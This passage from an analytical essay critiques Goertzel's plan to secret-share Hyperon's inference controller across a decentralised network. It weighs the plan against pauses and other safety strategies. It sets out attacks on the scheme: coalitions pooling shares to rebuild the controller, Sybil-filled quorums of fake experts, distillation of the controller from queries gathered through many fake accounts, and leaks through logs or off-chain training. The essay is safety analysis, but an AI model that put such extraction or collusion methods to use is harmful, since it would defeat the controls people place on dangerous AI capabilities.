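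The network also has to choose the quorum before it does the reasoning, when it can only guess which nodes will be necessary. Goertzel's measure of this, "essential laterality", needs a correction. He defines reasoning as having essential laterality of at least k if removing any group of fewer than k essential nodes makes it fail. By that definition, losing a single essential node would stop the reasoning for any k above one. He presumably means that no group of fewer than k nodes can reproduce the conclusion on its own.

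### Colluders and invented experts

Goertzel concedes that an authorised coalition can still ask for something harmful. Multiparty computation ensures that enough nodes take part, but not that their operators are wise or honest. He would add screening, rate limits and monitoring.

If a dishonest coalition holds enough shares to run the controller, its members can generally also combine those shares privately, rebuild the controller, and use it without the network, which is worse than approving one bad request. Goertzel's plan includes issuing new shares, but that wouldn't stop a coalition that holds enough current ones.

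This is a problem for the sliding scale of quorums. If a small committee can run the same controller on its own for moderate-risk tasks, it can probably steal the controller, however large the quorum for dangerous tasks. The network could use separate controllers for different risk levels, or always involve a large group in the computation and vary only who has to approve. Goertzel's post doesn't address this problem.

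He recognises that a Sybil attack could fill a quorum, and says the whole design depends on a real system of identity and reputation. Reputation slows this attack, but a patient attacker could run nodes honestly for a year before using them together. In the example above, 12 fake experts could provide the approvals from all four fields. Some specialist fields may have so few real experts that a few newcomers would form a majority.

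### Copying the controller by watching it

An attacker could also record what the controller does instead of attacking the shares. Each request and the step it produces make one training example. With enough examples, the attacker can train an ordinary model to predict the steps, a method called distillation. Goertzel considers this the main remaining attack because multiparty computation doesn't prevent it.

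His first defence is to limit what each query reveals. If the controller picks one of 1,000 possible actions, its answer contains at most about ten bits of information. The network would also limit how many queries each user could make, look for suspicious patterns and plant test tasks to catch people collecting data. But if the limit were 1,000 steps a day per user, someone with 1,000 fake accounts could still collect a million examples a day.

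Goertzel's second defence is to make the controller depend on constantly changing information, such as which nodes are available and which sources have recently contradicted each other, so that an imitation would go out of date. This would protect knowledge of the network's current state better than it would protect general reasoning skill. But he wants to protect the controller mainly for its abstract habits of reasoning, which work across many fields and so are likely to change slowly.

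A controller as small as Zhang and colleagues' router would take relatively little computation to run under secret sharing, but it might also be relatively easy to imitate. A large controller could be harder to imitate but too slow to run this way.

### Logs, training and the early network

Goertzel acknowledges that a single debugging log that recorded the controller in readable form would defeat the scheme. Training creates a similar risk. He wants the controller and the sensitive records it learns from to exist only as shares. But he also wants most of the statistical learning to happen off the blockchain in the normal way, and a machine that trained the controller that way would have a complete copy of it.

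The nodes could instead train it by multiparty computation, but this would be slow. Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021) estimated in *CRYPTGPU* that three servers would take just over a week to train AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on a small set of images. They estimated that the previous leading system would take more than a year.

Goertzel also admits that a young network won't have this protection, because it won't yet have collected enough experience to make the shared controller much better than a copy. An early network may be too weak to be very dangerous, but somebody could copy it and keep training the copy in private.

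### Whether the danger is in the controller

Goertzel's argument depends on Hyperon getting its most dangerous abilities from inference control. His team's agents don't yet provide evidence for this. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he describes an agent that found a flaw in a mathematical argument about honesty and designed software to check itself for similar errors. The agent ran on ordinary large language models with a thin layer of Hyperon's memory and reasoning, but without "sophisticated inference control", so much of its ability probably came from the language models.

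If that remains true, a thief could combine Hyperon's public code with a powerful language model without needing the controller. Under Goertzel's definition, this would be a failure if the combination passed the danger threshold. Secret-sharing the language model too would bring back the overhead he aims to avoid by protecting only a thin layer.

Goertzel offers a more general argument that safety need not reduce capability much. If there are several nearly equally capable ways to build an AI, and at least one is hard to copy, developers can choose that one and lose very little capability. This is true, but it assumes such a design exists, and a system that waits four seconds for each decision may not be nearly as capable as one that doesn't.

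### Is decentralised development safer?

Goertzel grants that decentralisation isn't safe in itself. He compares it with two alternatives, which he attributes to Anthropic and OpenAI: preparing to slow or pause AI development, and keeping the United States ahead while strengthening defences.

He thinks a pause is unenforceable because it assumes that advanced AI needs huge data centres that governments can monitor, whereas Hyperon is meant to run on scattered, ordinary hardware. He doubts OpenAI's approach because whoever holds a model's weights can train away its defensive behaviour, and because rivals will soon have the same abilities anyway. A company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own power, while a broad network would serve some mixture of its participants. He also expects that outsiders will find problems faster in a system whose reasoning they can inspect,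 and that a large network will improve faster than any stolen copy.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) similarly argues that people must build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future. Its model is the American system of checks and balances, which supports dividing power over AI but doesn't show that an open network is the best way to do it.

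The strongest reply to Goertzel is that Hyperon, if it succeeded on ordinary hardware, would help to remove the option of a pause, which he dismisses as unrealistic. A pause could still be monitored while the leading systems, including those his agents use, depend on large data centres. He believes that somebody will build a system that doesn't need them regardless, but if he is wrong, his project could make the world harder to protect.

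Openness also helps less when an attack is faster than any defence. Thousands of people looking for flaws can repair software, but Goertzel accepts that they can't recall a released pathogen. He also concedes that a state might reproduce the network's advantages outside it, and that rich participants could capture its governance, which he calls an unsolved problem. The network might also be very hard to stop, like Pluralis's design.

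His two posts are in tension over transparency. He praises Hyperon in the first because people can read its reasoning, but in the second he proposes hiding the most important part of that reasoning from everyone. Auditors could still see the steps the controller chose and check cryptographic proofs about it, but they couldn't read the whole controller to look for harmful tendencies. A company with a closed model can at least inspect the model's weights, although it may not understand them.

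### What SingularityNET has built

Goertzel links to an initial draft paper in his post and says the mathematics is just getting started. The post reports no prototype of the secret-shared controller and no measurements of its speed or resistance to imitation. His team has built tools for spreading Hyperon's knowledge across many machines and is still debugging and scaling them.

The blockchain is also at an early stage. The roadmap on ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain* page marks the first development network as complete and a test network as in progress. Work has not started on the first part of the chain meant for Hyperon, on outside security audits or on democratic governance. The roadmap doesn't list the protected controller, and mentions multiparty computation only for users' wallets. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, describes ASI:Chain as still in development. SingularityNET has not yet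 given its agents the sophisticated controller that the scheme is supposed to protect.
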